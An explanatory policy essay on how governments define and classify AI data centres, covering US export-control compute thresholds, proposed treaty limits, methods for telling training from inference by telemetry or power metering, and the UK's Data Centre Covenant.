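A single chip's score doesn't measure how many chips a buyer has, and a large training run needs thousands. The Biden administration tried to close this gap in its last week with the AI Diffusion Rule. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that any export of advanced chips, even to an ally, raised the risk of theft or diversion. It also accepted that foreign companies needed chips to develop useful applications and that American developers might need clusters abroad. The rule therefore required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and used exceptions and quotas to set how much computing power each place could have.

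Companies in the United States and 18 close partners faced few limits at home. The US government would normally refuse sales to China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Every other country got a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, summed across all the chips it imported, or about 50,000 H100s. A company could also order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without drawing on the national quota.

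Companies that passed a security review had larger allowances. A local company could build up to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in a country by the end of 2027. Big cloud companies from the favoured group of countries could spread their chips more widely, but could place no more than 25% of their total computing power outside the group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies had to keep at least half in the United States.

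If Site D had belonged to a Swiss drug company, the quota would have applied, because Switzerland was not among the 18 partners. Site D's 5,700 H100s total about 90 million TPP, more than three years' worth of licence-free orders, and buying them under licence would have used 11% of the country's quota. Site C's 57,000 chips total about 905 million TPP, so without special status its owner could not have bought them all, even if Switzerland had bought no other chips.

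The quotas would have controlled where the chips were, but a drug company in Basel can rent computing power in Texas. This made the quotas less effective at limiting what Swiss companies could do with AI. They were better suited to limiting how many chips a thief, a smuggler or a later government could get hold of in Switzerland.

Most of the obligations would have started on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule's text remained in the regulations for another year and a half. In August 2026, the licensing instructions reproduced by CustomsMobile, a trade regulation website, still contained a method for calculating TPP for countries with an allocation.

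### What replaced the quotas

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The replacement has no national quotas. It adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which advanced chips generally need a licence, with an exemption for American-owned buyers. About 40 countries were already on that list, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

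Under the new customer threshold, a supplier needs a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that this is about 750 H100s. Those chips would need about 1 MW, and their peak in 8-bit arithmetic is 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about a sixty-fifth of the 2023 cluster threshold.

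The 2026 rule's much lower threshold makes sense because the rule has a narrower purpose, which is to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models on rented chips. The 2023 order was meant to find the largest clusters in America without burdening other operators. If 750 H100s ran at their 16-bit peak for a year, they would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a quarter of the order's threshold for reportable models. At realistic efficiency, they would perform closer to a tenth of it.

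A threshold in operations per second does not account for how long a customer uses the computing power. A customer that rents 13 million TPP for one afternoon crosses the threshold, while one that rents 11 million TPP for three years does not, even though it gets far more computing.

### Adding up sites and chips

Fast links between data centres are making "one cluster" harder to define, as developers try to train a single model across several sites. An owner who divides capacity between sites can also stay under any limit on the size of one site, intentionally or not. The 2023 definition allowed this because it covered only clusters within a single data centre. BIS's 2024 proposal relied on the links alone, which made it unclear where a cluster ends, since nearly all large data centres are connected in some way.

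The November rule adds together "linked data centers". Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes these as including sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. The test depends on how the sites work together, so a regulator can't apply it by looking only at their locations. Many cloud companies copy data between regions as a backup, and they will want to know whether that alone makes two sites count as linked.

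Another American definition, in the 2022 export rules quoted by KPMG (2022), includes physical volume. It defines a "supercomputer" as a system with at least 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ FLOP/s) of 64-bit capacity, or 200 petaflops of 32-bit capacity, within 41,600 cubic feet or less, which is roughly a room 20 metres square and 3 metres high. About 3,000 H100s would reach the 64-bit threshold. Site D, though far too small for the 2023 cluster definition, would count as a supercomputer if most of its chips were in one such room. The definition applies to exports for supercomputers in China and certain other countries, so a drug company's site in New Jersey would have no duties under it.

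Adding up peak speeds also overstates what a site with several generations of chips can do. Colossus 1's mismatched chips and slow links reportedly frustrated its owner, but a sum of TPP reflects neither problem. A measured speed would be more realistic. The Top500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a standard problem, and BIS could ask for a similar test. But the result depends on software and on the effort put into the test, and an operator hoping to avoid regulation has no reason to try hard. Peak speed overstates what every site can do, but it is hard to manipulate and an inspector can calculate it from an invoice.

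Old chips remain a problem for any threshold based on total computing power. Three older chips may have the same combined TPP as one new chip, and BIS would count them in full. But the older chips use more electricity and need more links, so their owner may find them worthless for frontier training.

### How a fixed threshold ages

American regulators had trouble using computing speed as a dividing line long before AI chips. Cold War export controls scored computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, and the government kept raising the threshold as ordinary machines caught up. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, was fast enough to come under the controls, and Apple advertised it as a weapon. By 2006 the formula itself had failed. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (Federal Register, 2006) explained that the old formula equated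 systems built from cheap, widely available processors with specialised supercomputers that mattered much more to national security.

The 2006 replacement measure for supercomputer controls counted only operations on numbers of 64 bits or longer, which scientists use for simulations such as those of nuclear weapons. AI then moved to shorter numbers. An H100 is about 29 times slower on 64-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones, so the 2006 measure gives a poor idea of what an AI chip can do.

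The 10²⁰ threshold would have aged very quickly, because the record for a single site has been doubling every seven months by Epoch AI's count:

record after *t* months = record today × 2^(*t*/7)

That is growth of about 3.3 times a year. When Commerce published its proposal in September 2024, perhaps one cluster in the world exceeded the threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. By the end of November 2026, Colossus 2's peak was 29 times the threshold in 8-bit arithmetic, and each of the five largest sites had at least seven times the threshold even in 16-bit arithmetic.

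Smaller sites are also approaching the threshold. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, Site D would have an 8-bit peak of about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If chips kept becoming 40% more energy-efficient each year and the drug company kept replacing its old ones, its 8 MW cluster would pass 10²⁰ FLOP/s in about five years. A rule that once covered a few large technology companies would then also cover the research computers of mid-sized companies.

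Better methods also increase what a given amount of computing can achieve. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, though their range was wide, from five to 14 months. If that pace has continued, a training run of 10²⁶ operations in late 2026 would produce a far better model than a run of the same size would have when Biden signed the order.

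Because of these trends, a regulator who wants to cover only the largest developers should keep raising the threshold, while one who wants to cover every site that could produce a model of a certain ability should keep lowering it.

Defining the threshold relative to the largest training run or cluster is one way to avoid constantly revising it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028. If the threshold instead covered models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, they expected it to include about 14 to 16 models a year. For clusters, the same rule would set the threshold at a tenth of Colossus 2's peak, or 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, which would include Site B and exclude Site C.

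A relative threshold has a drawback that Kumar and Manning's figures don't reflect. A site could drop off the list because someone else built a larger one, even though its own chips were as capable as before. Officials would also need a reliable figure for the largest cluster, and outside estimates can go out of date within weeks.

### Is computing power a good sign of danger?

The best-known defence of such thresholds is Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which concerns models more than buildings. They argue that models trained with more computing tend to be more capable, and that more capable models tend to pose greater risks. Regulators can measure the amount of computing used, estimate it before training begins and check it from outside. Computing is also expensive, so a high threshold does not affect small companies and most academics. Heim and Koessler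 propose using the threshold as an initial filter to decide who gets a closer look, but do not think it should determine by itself which safety measures a developer must take.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, was much more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She pointed out that the relationship between computing and performance keeps changing, and that many smaller recent models outperform larger, older ones. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run in ways that a count of operations may miss. She thought governments had chosen thresholds without good evidence that risk increases at those levels, and recommended making any thresholds adjustable and combining them with other measures of risk.

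Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, also criticised Commerce's reliance on computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. She objected to the proposal under which only the best-funded companies would have reported.

Much of the disagreement depends on what follows from crossing the threshold. If the owner only has to send Commerce a quarterly email, a crude threshold is good enough, because wrongly including a harmless cluster creates some paperwork. Hooker's objections are much stronger if a government uses the number to forbid something or treats everything below it as safe. Site D is the obvious example of what the second policy would miss, because a specialised biology model needs so little computing that no threshold aimed at very large systems will catch it.

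Some objections to compute thresholds for models don't apply to thresholds for clusters. A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations becomes less meaningful if developers improve models in other ways, such as letting them reason for longer before answering. That still takes chips, so a large cluster remains important even if the training runs on it shrink. A cluster threshold does miss stolen or openly published models, since a copy of a very capable model may run on a single eight-chip server. Finding the largest clusters therefore helps officials learn who may be creating such models, but not where people are using them.

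### Treaty limits of a few chips

Some campaigners want an international treaty with cluster limits thousands of times lower. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, suggested in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody should have more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. They believe that building a superhuman AI with present methods would probably cause human extinction.

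In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would require owners to move any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s to a declared site where inspectors could monitor it. It would also ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the 2023 reporting threshold for models.

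| Measure | H100s, without sparsity |
|---|---|
| US cluster threshold, 2023, in 8-bit arithmetic | 51,000 |
| Diffusion Rule's basic quota for a middle-tier country, 2025 | 50,000 |
| US threshold for remote access, 2026 | 750 |
| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | 16 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | 8 |

The limit is as low as sixteen H100s because the ban starts at only 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s have a combined 16-bit peak of 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so they would need two years at full speed to perform that many operations. Anyone trying to break the ban in secret would need either years or many more chips than the limit allows.

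Site D has over 350 times the limit, so the drug company could keep its cluster only under inspection. A university department with three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would need inspection too. Inspectors would have an enormous number of sites to find. Whether this is worth it depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is. People who share Yudkowsky and Soares's fears will regard the inconvenience to universities as trivial, but others will see the limit as a ban on much ordinary research.

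Low thresholds also become outdated as chips improve. MIRI's limit of sixteen H100s equals a combined TPP of about 253,000. A single server with eight of Nvidia's next-generation B200 chips has about 288,000, so a company that bought one such server would exceed the limit.

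## Training, inference or ordinary computing: judging a site by its workload

Some official schemes classify data centres by workload, the kind of task the computers run, because a cluster's peak speed shows only what its owner could do with it. Workload is closer than size or speed to what concerns many officials, because training a powerful AI model carries very different risks from hosting shop websites. But an operator can change the workload within hours, and outsiders can rarely check it.

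### Four kinds of work

A data centre's workload can include general cloud work, scientific simulation, AI training and AI inference. General cloud work, such as websites, databases, email and business software, involves huge numbers of small, mostly unrelated tasks, and ordinary CPU servers handle most of it. Scientific simulation uses equations to calculate, step by step, how something physical behaves, such as a storm, a protein or an exploding warhead. The machines have to exchange results after each step, so simulation, like AI training, needs fast links between them.

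These functions overlap in practice. A UK government evidence annex on compute describes high-performance clusters, where simulations usually run, as combinations of CPUs and GPUs, so a simulation site can hold the same kind of chips as an AI site. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI forecasting model every day alongside its physics-based one, so it uses both inference and simulation to forecast the weather.

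Training also comes in stages. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud companies could help regulators, distinguishes the main training run from "enhancement", which refines a trained model with a smaller set of data. A rule about training has to specify whether enhancement counts, because otherwise it could cover a company that spends an afternoon adapting an existing model.

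### Executive Order 14318

In July 2025 Donald Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for large data centres. The order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new load "dedicated to AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation".

Synthetic data generation uses one model to write text or solve problems that help train another. The calculations are inference, but their purpose is training. Officials don't have to decide which it is, because the order counts all four activities equally towards the 100 MW. This suits an order meant to get AI sites built quickly. The wording is less clear about simulation. A supercomputer that models the climate with ordinary equations counts if "AI" applies only to inference, or to inference and training,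 but not if it applies to every item on the list.

The load also has to be new. A cloud company could add a great deal of AI capacity by replacing the ordinary servers on an existing 300 MW campus with AI chips, but the conversion would not count if the campus drew no more power.

The order's benefits go to "Qualifying Projects", and a project can qualify in four ways: its sponsor commits at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 MW of load, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. Any facility that meets the order's definition of a Data Center Project already adds more than 100 MW, so it qualifies automatically. The other routes matter mainly for projects that supply data centres, such as power lines and turbine factories. A smaller data centre can't use the national security route, because it isn't a Data Center Project.

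The order doesn't specify whether "load" includes cooling, which matters for Site C, the 80 MW cloud site that runs AI models for consumers and a defence ministry. If cooling is excluded, the site falls below the threshold, whatever the ministry does there. If cooling is included, Epoch AI's multipliers put the site's total power between 96 and 112 MW, which could be above or below the threshold. Site B, the 300 MW training campus, qualifies easily if its load is new.

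"Dedicated" is the hardest word to apply, and the order leaves it undefined. Suppose a new 150 MW cloud site has AI chips that draw 120 MW, plus some ordinary servers. For 12 hours a day the chips answer requests to a chatbot. Demand halves overnight, so the operator rents half of them to film studios for rendering. The site could have three different AI loads:

| Reading of "dedicated" | AI load | Over 100 MW? |
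|---|---|---|
| Equipped for AI | 120 MW | Yes |
| Used for AI, averaged over the day | 90 MW | No |
| Used for nothing else | 60 MW | No |

Officials have to classify the project before it opens, so they will probably rely on the developer's plans, which favours the first reading. The order has no procedure for checking later what the site runs. This is tolerable for a construction permit, because a gas pipeline has the same effect on a wetland whatever the computers do. Unchecked plans would be a poor basis for any rule about what the site may be used for.

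### China's three types

In October 2023, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and five other government bodies published an action plan that sorts sites into general data centres, intelligent computing centres and supercomputing centres. Broadly, general centres run on CPUs, intelligent centres on AI chips, and supercomputing centres on machines built for scientific simulation. The plan aimed for more than 300 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s of national computing capacity by 2025, with intelligent computing making up 35%.

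The names mostly describe equipment, although they sound like functions. Sites B and C would both be intelligent computing centres, even though one trains models and the other runs them. Classifying by equipment is good enough for a planner who wants to know whether the country is buying enough AI chips, and it still works when a site's workload changes by the hour.

Another Chinese programme does depend on workload. When the government launched "East Data, West Computing" in 2022, officials suggested moving backups and offline processing to western regions, where land and power are cheap, and keeping work that needs quick responses, including AI inference, near the eastern cities.

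Demand does not always follow such plans. In March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* relayed Chinese reports that up to 80% of the country's newly built computing capacity was unused. Companies had built sites in remote places to train models, but customers then wanted inference close to their users. The chips still fit the "intelligent" label, but they were too far from users for the work available.

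### The case for singling out training

Neither government's definition separates training from inference, yet many proposals for governing AI depend on doing so. The case for treating training as the strategic function goes like this:

1. The most capable AI models will matter greatly to national power and public safety.
2. A developer needs a very large training run to create such a model.
3. A very large run needs a very large cluster, which few sites have.
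4. Running the finished model takes far fewer chips, so it can happen almost anywhere.
5. A government that watches and protects the training sites therefore covers the places where new abilities appear. To cover inference, it would have to follow a much larger number of ordinary cloud sites.

Heim, Fist and colleagues give some support for this. They argue that new abilities and their risks tend to appear first in models that need a great deal of computing, and that training is a practical stage to monitor because its demands are so heavy. The main objections have grown stronger since their study came out in early 2024.

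The first difficulty in judging a site by its workload is that the best chips can do both training and inference. The OECD sorts the chips that cloud companies rent out into tiers. Chips in the top tier, such as Nvidia's A100, can do training, fine-tuning and inference; the next tier can do fine-tuning and inference; and the third can do only inference. No tier is limited to training, so any site with the best chips can switch to inference, and a site that does only inference can often switch to training. Google introduced its Ironwood chip in April 2025 as one for "the age of inference", and by November it was advertising the same chip for large-scale training.

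One defence of the argument is that training needs fast links between chips, which scattered inference servers may lack. A few servers in a city-centre building do lack them, but a site like C is much less likely to. Its 57,000 H100s, if well connected, could perform 10²⁶ operations in 20 days at peak speed.

Reinforcement learning makes training hard to separate from inference. A model attempts a huge number of practice problems, a program marks the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and the developers of OpenRLHF, a widely used open-source program for such training, say it takes up 80% of the training time. The method has also become a much bigger part of training. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used more than ten times as much computing for reinforcement learning as before.

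A model's attempts at practice problems don't have to be generated in the same place as the rest of its training. In May 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a model trained using attempts generated on volunteers' machines around the world. The model was small by frontier standards, so the project shows only that the method works at that scale. A government that looked for one big training site would have missed most of the machines involved.

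Developers can also get more ability out of a finished model by letting it reason longer before it answers. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% when it could use about 172 times as much computing. On this evidence, a large inference site can produce results that a small one running the same model could not. But a year later ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, against an estimated $4,500 for o3. Heavy spending at answer time seems to make an ability available a year or so before better models make it cheap.

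Finally, the work that governments fear or want from AI is done by models that have already been trained. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80–90% of the work. The hackers were running inference on a commercial service, which probably needed few chips, so the case is a better argument for watching customers than for watching large sites.

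A site's size matters more when someone wants to run a great many AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). DeepSeek said in early 2025 that one of its servers, with eight Nvidia H800 chips, produced about 14,800 tokens, or word fragments, per second, and that each user received about 20 per second. At those rates, a server could serve about 740 users or agents at a time. If Site C did as well with half of its servers and used the rest to read the agents' instructions and documents, it could run about 2.6 million agents at once. Site B has nearly four times as many chips, so it could run about 10 million once its developer stopped using it for training.

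Singling out training still makes sense if the purpose is to find out who will produce the next generation of models. It is a much weaker guide to which sites a country would miss most in a crisis, when the number of agents it could run might matter more than a model due in six months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to enforce rules through chips, warns that the distinction between training and inference "may cease to be a reliable governance boundary" as inference and fine-tuning become more powerful. It also notes that no comprehensive framework yet exists for governing inference.

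### What a cloud provider can see

A rule based on workload requires someone to identify the workload. At a cloud site, the obvious candidate is the provider. Providers usually promise not to look at their customers' code or data, but Heim, Fist and colleagues found, from public documents and interviews with six providers, that a provider can still learn a good deal about the workload.

The bill is the simplest source. A provider knows which chips a customer rented, how they were connected and for how long, and this sets a ceiling on what the customer can have done:

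most operations possible = number of chips × peak speed × time

A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 16-bit arithmetic, about a fortieth of the former US reporting threshold of 10²⁶. The provider can therefore rule out a training run of 10²⁶ operations on those chips from the invoice alone, but a customer could divide such a run among several providers.

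To keep their machines working, providers also typically record power use and the traffic between servers, and some record how busy each chip and its memory are. In 2024 Heim, Fist and colleagues expected a frontier training run to stand out because it would keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, exchange data between them in regular patterns and send little to the internet. They suggested asking large customers to declare their workloads and then checking the declarations against these signals.

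A provider could not learn from any of this which model a customer was training, or on what data. "Confidential computing", which uses protected areas of a chip to prove facts about a task without revealing the rest, might eventually help. Relying on the provider also works only where the provider and the user are different companies. Site B's developer owns its campus, so a regulator would be relying on the company it wanted to check.

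### How accurate are the classifiers?

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested how well software can recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They ran 162 workloads on nine types of GPU, for about 1,400 runs, and trained a program to distinguish training from everything else using these readings. It was right 98.2% of the time. Rahman works at MIRI, whose draft treaty on superintelligence would need this kind of check.

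The program is 98.2% accurate, but most of its alarms could still be false if undeclared training is rare. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged about 3.1% of other work. Suppose a provider applied it once to 10,000 jobs, ten of which were undeclared training. It would probably catch all ten, but it would also flag about 306 other jobs, so only about 3% of its alarms would be real. Longer observation and follow-up questions would reduce the number of false alarms, but a provider should not report a customer to the government on the basis of one alarm.

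In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari also disguised training as other work and then improved the detector. The improved detector recognised every disguise it had already seen. Against unfamiliar disguises designed by someone who knew how an earlier version worked, it caught 43–87%. It caught at least 99.6% of cases in which training used several chips together, though these tests used no more than eight chips.

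One argument is that energy use will always reveal training to some extent. For each piece of text, inference needs one pass through the model, while training also needs a calculation about twice as large to work out how to adjust the model, so it uses roughly three times the energy. A developer can spread out that energy use or hide it among other work, but only by training more slowly.

The readings come from the chips, so a site owner with full control of the machines could falsify them. Gargiulo (2026) avoided this problem in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* by using an external probe to measure the electricity going into a single Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. The method separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models the software had not been trained on. It would be hard to use on a large site, where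 someone would have to attach a probe to each chip.

### A meter at the edge of the site

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one meter outside the operator's control could detect AI training across a whole site. Their method relies on a regular pattern in large training runs, in which power drops by about 30% roughly once a second, each time the chips stop calculating to pool their results. Inference servers start and finish requests at different moments, so their combined power doesn't show this pattern.

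The beat drifts when a chip slows down or the weather warms up. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that tracks a faint signal as its frequency changes. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two readings a second.

There are 288 five-minute periods in a day, so a 1% rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. To avoid this, they combine the periods. For each one they calculate *p*, the proportion of simulated training-free periods that look at least as much like training. They turn this into a score, multiply the scores together, and raise the alarm when the total passes 1,000:

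score = 1 ÷ (2 × √*p*)

An unremarkable period with *p* = 0.5 scores 0.7, which lowers the running product. A suspicious period with *p* = 0.01 scores 5, and five in a row multiply to 3,125, enough to raise an alarm after 25 minutes. In 2,000 simulated days at innocent sites, this method raised three false alarms.

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who tried to hide the beat. Most methods failed or slowed training badly. The most successful one was still undetected after a day in 13% of runs, but in a small experiment it needed 93% more computing to train a model equally well.

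These simulation results are promising, but nobody has yet repeated them at a real site. The training half of the simulation uses published measurements, while the researchers had to construct the inference half and could not check it against real data. The method detects any regular cycle, so servers that process big batches of documents could look like training. If an operator installed batteries to help the grid, they could smooth out the cycle before it reached the meter. The simulated training runs all follow a regular cycle, and a reinforcement learning run that spends most of its time generating attempts would probably be harder to recognise.

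### Clues without a meter

Most outsiders have much less detailed power data than two readings a second. Electricity companies commonly record a customer's use every 15 or 30 minutes, which is far too infrequent to show a one-second cycle. Those records could show whether demand rises and falls with the waking hours of nearby users, as inference often would, or stays level all night.

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left only about 3% of the power supply spare, because the chips all peak together, while inference left about 21%. A site that constantly runs close to its power limit is therefore somewhat more likely to be training, though a busy inference site could look similar.

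The same paper cites tests in which AI servers rated at 10.2 kW peaked at 8.4 kW. An analyst who saw 100 MW going into such servers and divided by the rated figure would estimate 9,800 servers, when there might be 11,900.

Satellite images also can't show whether a site is used for training or inference, because the rooftop equipment is the same for both. At most, they can show a very large cooling system on a small building, which suggests densely packed AI chips.

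Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, instead used company reports, government papers and news from 2015 to 2025 about six firms: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Apple. Software retrieved the relevant passages, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, predicted where each firm would build AI data centres by 2030. For each site, the model also estimated the number of chips used for training and for inference, their average power and how busy they were. Chen and colleagues calculated the site's electricity use from those estimates.

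They concluded that North America, western Europe and the Asia-Pacific region would hold over 90% of the six firms' AI computing capacity. They also expected the firms' data centres to use between 239 and 295 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from about 118 in 2024.

One formula in the study gives reason for caution. A region's chance of getting a new site depends on *S*, a score from −1 to +1 for how positively the documents describe it, and *R*, how relevant they are:

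chance for region *i* = (*Sᵢ* × *Rᵢ*) ÷ (sum of *S* × *R* over all regions)

If three regions have equally relevant documents and *S* scores of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.3, the formula gives them chances of 80%, 50% and −30%. Chen and colleagues may have prevented negative chances in their software, but the published formula allows them.

They checked only the model's total electricity use, which came close to the 265 terawatt-hours they derived from an IEA forecast. The model's total depends heavily on growth rates they chose, so the match is little evidence that the model put the sites in the right places and no evidence that it separated training chips from inference chips correctly. Many of the sites were also predictions, which nobody can check yet. The method might be an inexpensive way to list sites for investigation, but it can't be used to classify a particular building.

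### Sorting countries by their chips

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, the Oxford researchers Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins recorded which Nvidia GPUs six large American and Chinese cloud providers advertised in each of their 187 cloud regions in October 2023. A cloud region is a group of connected data centres in one area. They treated the H100 and A100 as chips for training, and the V100, from 2017, as more suitable for inference.

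| Group | Countries | Best chips in public clouds |
|---|---|---|
| "Compute North" | The US, China and 15 others | H100 or A100 |
| "Compute South" | 13 | V100 |
| "Compute Desert" | All the rest | None |

Only nine regions offered H100s, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. The Oxford team interviewed ten experts to explain the pattern. Several said that developers can send training work to distant American sites with little loss of speed, but a voice assistant needs to be near its users, so older chips had spread more evenly.

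The census is a sensible first map, but it records which chips are on offer, not what customers do with them. Lehdonvirta and colleagues could not determine how many chips each region had, and they left out Google's TPUs and private clusters. Finland falls into the Compute Desert because its only cloud region had no GPUs, although the country also hosts LUMI, a European supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs.

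The line between training and inference chips also shifts over time. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its best model of 2020, on V100s. Three years later, the Oxford team classed the V100 as an inference chip. A country can therefore fall from the training group to the inference group without losing any chips.

A later Oxford count, summarised in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found AI chips in 132 of 225 cloud regions, spread over 33 countries. Twenty-four of the countries had hardware for training and nine had hardware only for inference. Brazil was the only South American country on the list, whereas the 2023 census had also found V100s in Argentina, Chile and Peru. Either the providers had withdrawn the old chips or the researchers no longer counted them.

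### Sites B and C

The table applies these methods to the two large AI sites, assuming that Site C belongs to one of the six cloud providers and that both sites use H100s.

| Method | Site B: trains models, 300 MW | Site C: runs finished models, 80 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14318 | Qualifies, if the load is new | Depends on whether cooling counts |
| China's three types | Intelligent | Intelligent |
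| Oxford census | Not counted | Training-grade |
| Power meter at the edge of the site | Training | Inference, unless batch work looks like training |

The Oxford method gets both sites wrong if the aim is to classify them by workload. It leaves out Site B, which is used only for training, because the campus is private. It would label Site C training-grade because customers can rent H100s there, even if none of them trains anything. That label fairly describes what Site C could do, and a government planning for an emergency might prefer to classify sites that way.

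If Site B's developer finished its training run on a Friday and used the campus to answer users' requests from Monday, the change would show only in the site's meter readings. The site would have the same chips and power supply, so every classification based on them would stay the same. The developer could start training again the following week.

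## What "strategic" means, and who decides

Governments also call some data centres "strategic", a word with no agreed definition. In Australia's hosting scheme, a company earns the "strategic" grade partly by letting the government set conditions on who owns it. Britain will soon use the label to help decide which sites get electricity first, but ministers have not yet explained which sites it covers.

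### Three reasons to call compute strategic

Compute can be strategic because services depend on it. The London hospital server rooms that failed in the 2022 heatwave were strategic in this sense, although they gave Britain no advantage over rivals and ministers were not trying to get more of them built.

Compute can also give a country a military or economic advantage. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) argues that countries leading in AI will be better able to secure their future prosperity. A cluster can matter in this way even if only its owner depends on it. In 2021 High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips for its own research, and no ministry is known to have asked for it. After the fund's offshoot DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that rivalled the best American ones, politicians in Washington began to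 treat the company's chips as a security problem.

Finally, a government may call compute strategic because it wants someone to build it. Chinese officials, for example, encouraged remote computing centres, many of which reportedly went unused. An idle centre supports no services and gives no advantage, but it still counts towards a national target.

Each reason calls for a different kind of help. A hospital's server room already has a grid connection but needs backups and quick repairs. A cluster that trains valuable models needs protection from theft, and an unbuilt site needs permits and power.

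British policy gives all three reasons. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) argues that the UK cannot rely entirely on infrastructure abroad as AI becomes integral to the health service and defence, and that countries able to host data centres will be better placed to shape the future of AI. It estimates that protecting the national interest will require 6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030, equal to 20 campuses the size of Site B and about three times the capacity of all UK data centres today.

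The 6 GW figure predates this argument. Engadget's *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction* attributes it to the UK Compute Roadmap, a policy paper first published in 2025, as the capacity needed to meet AI's growing demand. A demand forecast would match the minimum for national security only by coincidence, so it is hard to tell how much of the 6 GW Britain would need in a crisis. According to CNA's *UK's Healey offers grid access incentives for critical data centres*, John Healey, the finance minister, told Parliament that he wanted sensitive data used by public services and the armed forces to stay in Britain. That aim alone would need only a small part of the 6 GW, because storing files takes far less power than running AI models.

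### The Covenant's five tests

HM Treasury published the Covenant on 28 October 2026, the day of Healey's budget. It encourages every data centre to meet five tests, and strategic ones must meet them to get extra government help. The table combines the Treasury's text with Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), a blog post that summarises it.

| Test | What developers should do | Extra expectations of strategic sites |
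|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | Cover the energy costs they create and make credible commitments for the grid capacity they request | None stated |
| Local communities | Meet existing planning requirements | Agree a Local Benefit Plan, with "substantial investment" linked to the site's size |
| Environment | Design new sites for a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or better, save water and reuse heat where practical | Report every year on energy, water, emissions and heat |
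| Jobs and suppliers | Create local jobs, pay for apprenticeships and favour British suppliers | The most important sites should contribute to British AI hardware |
| Security | Offer public services secure access to compute, work with the National Cyber Security Centre and join government exercises | None stated |

Most of these tests concern how a developer behaves, so a site could pass them without mattering much to the country. Only the security test, and perhaps the hardware expectation, has much to do with national importance. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) observes that security is really the government's reason for wanting the sites. The tests are conditions for receiving help, so the government has to decide separately which sites are strategic.

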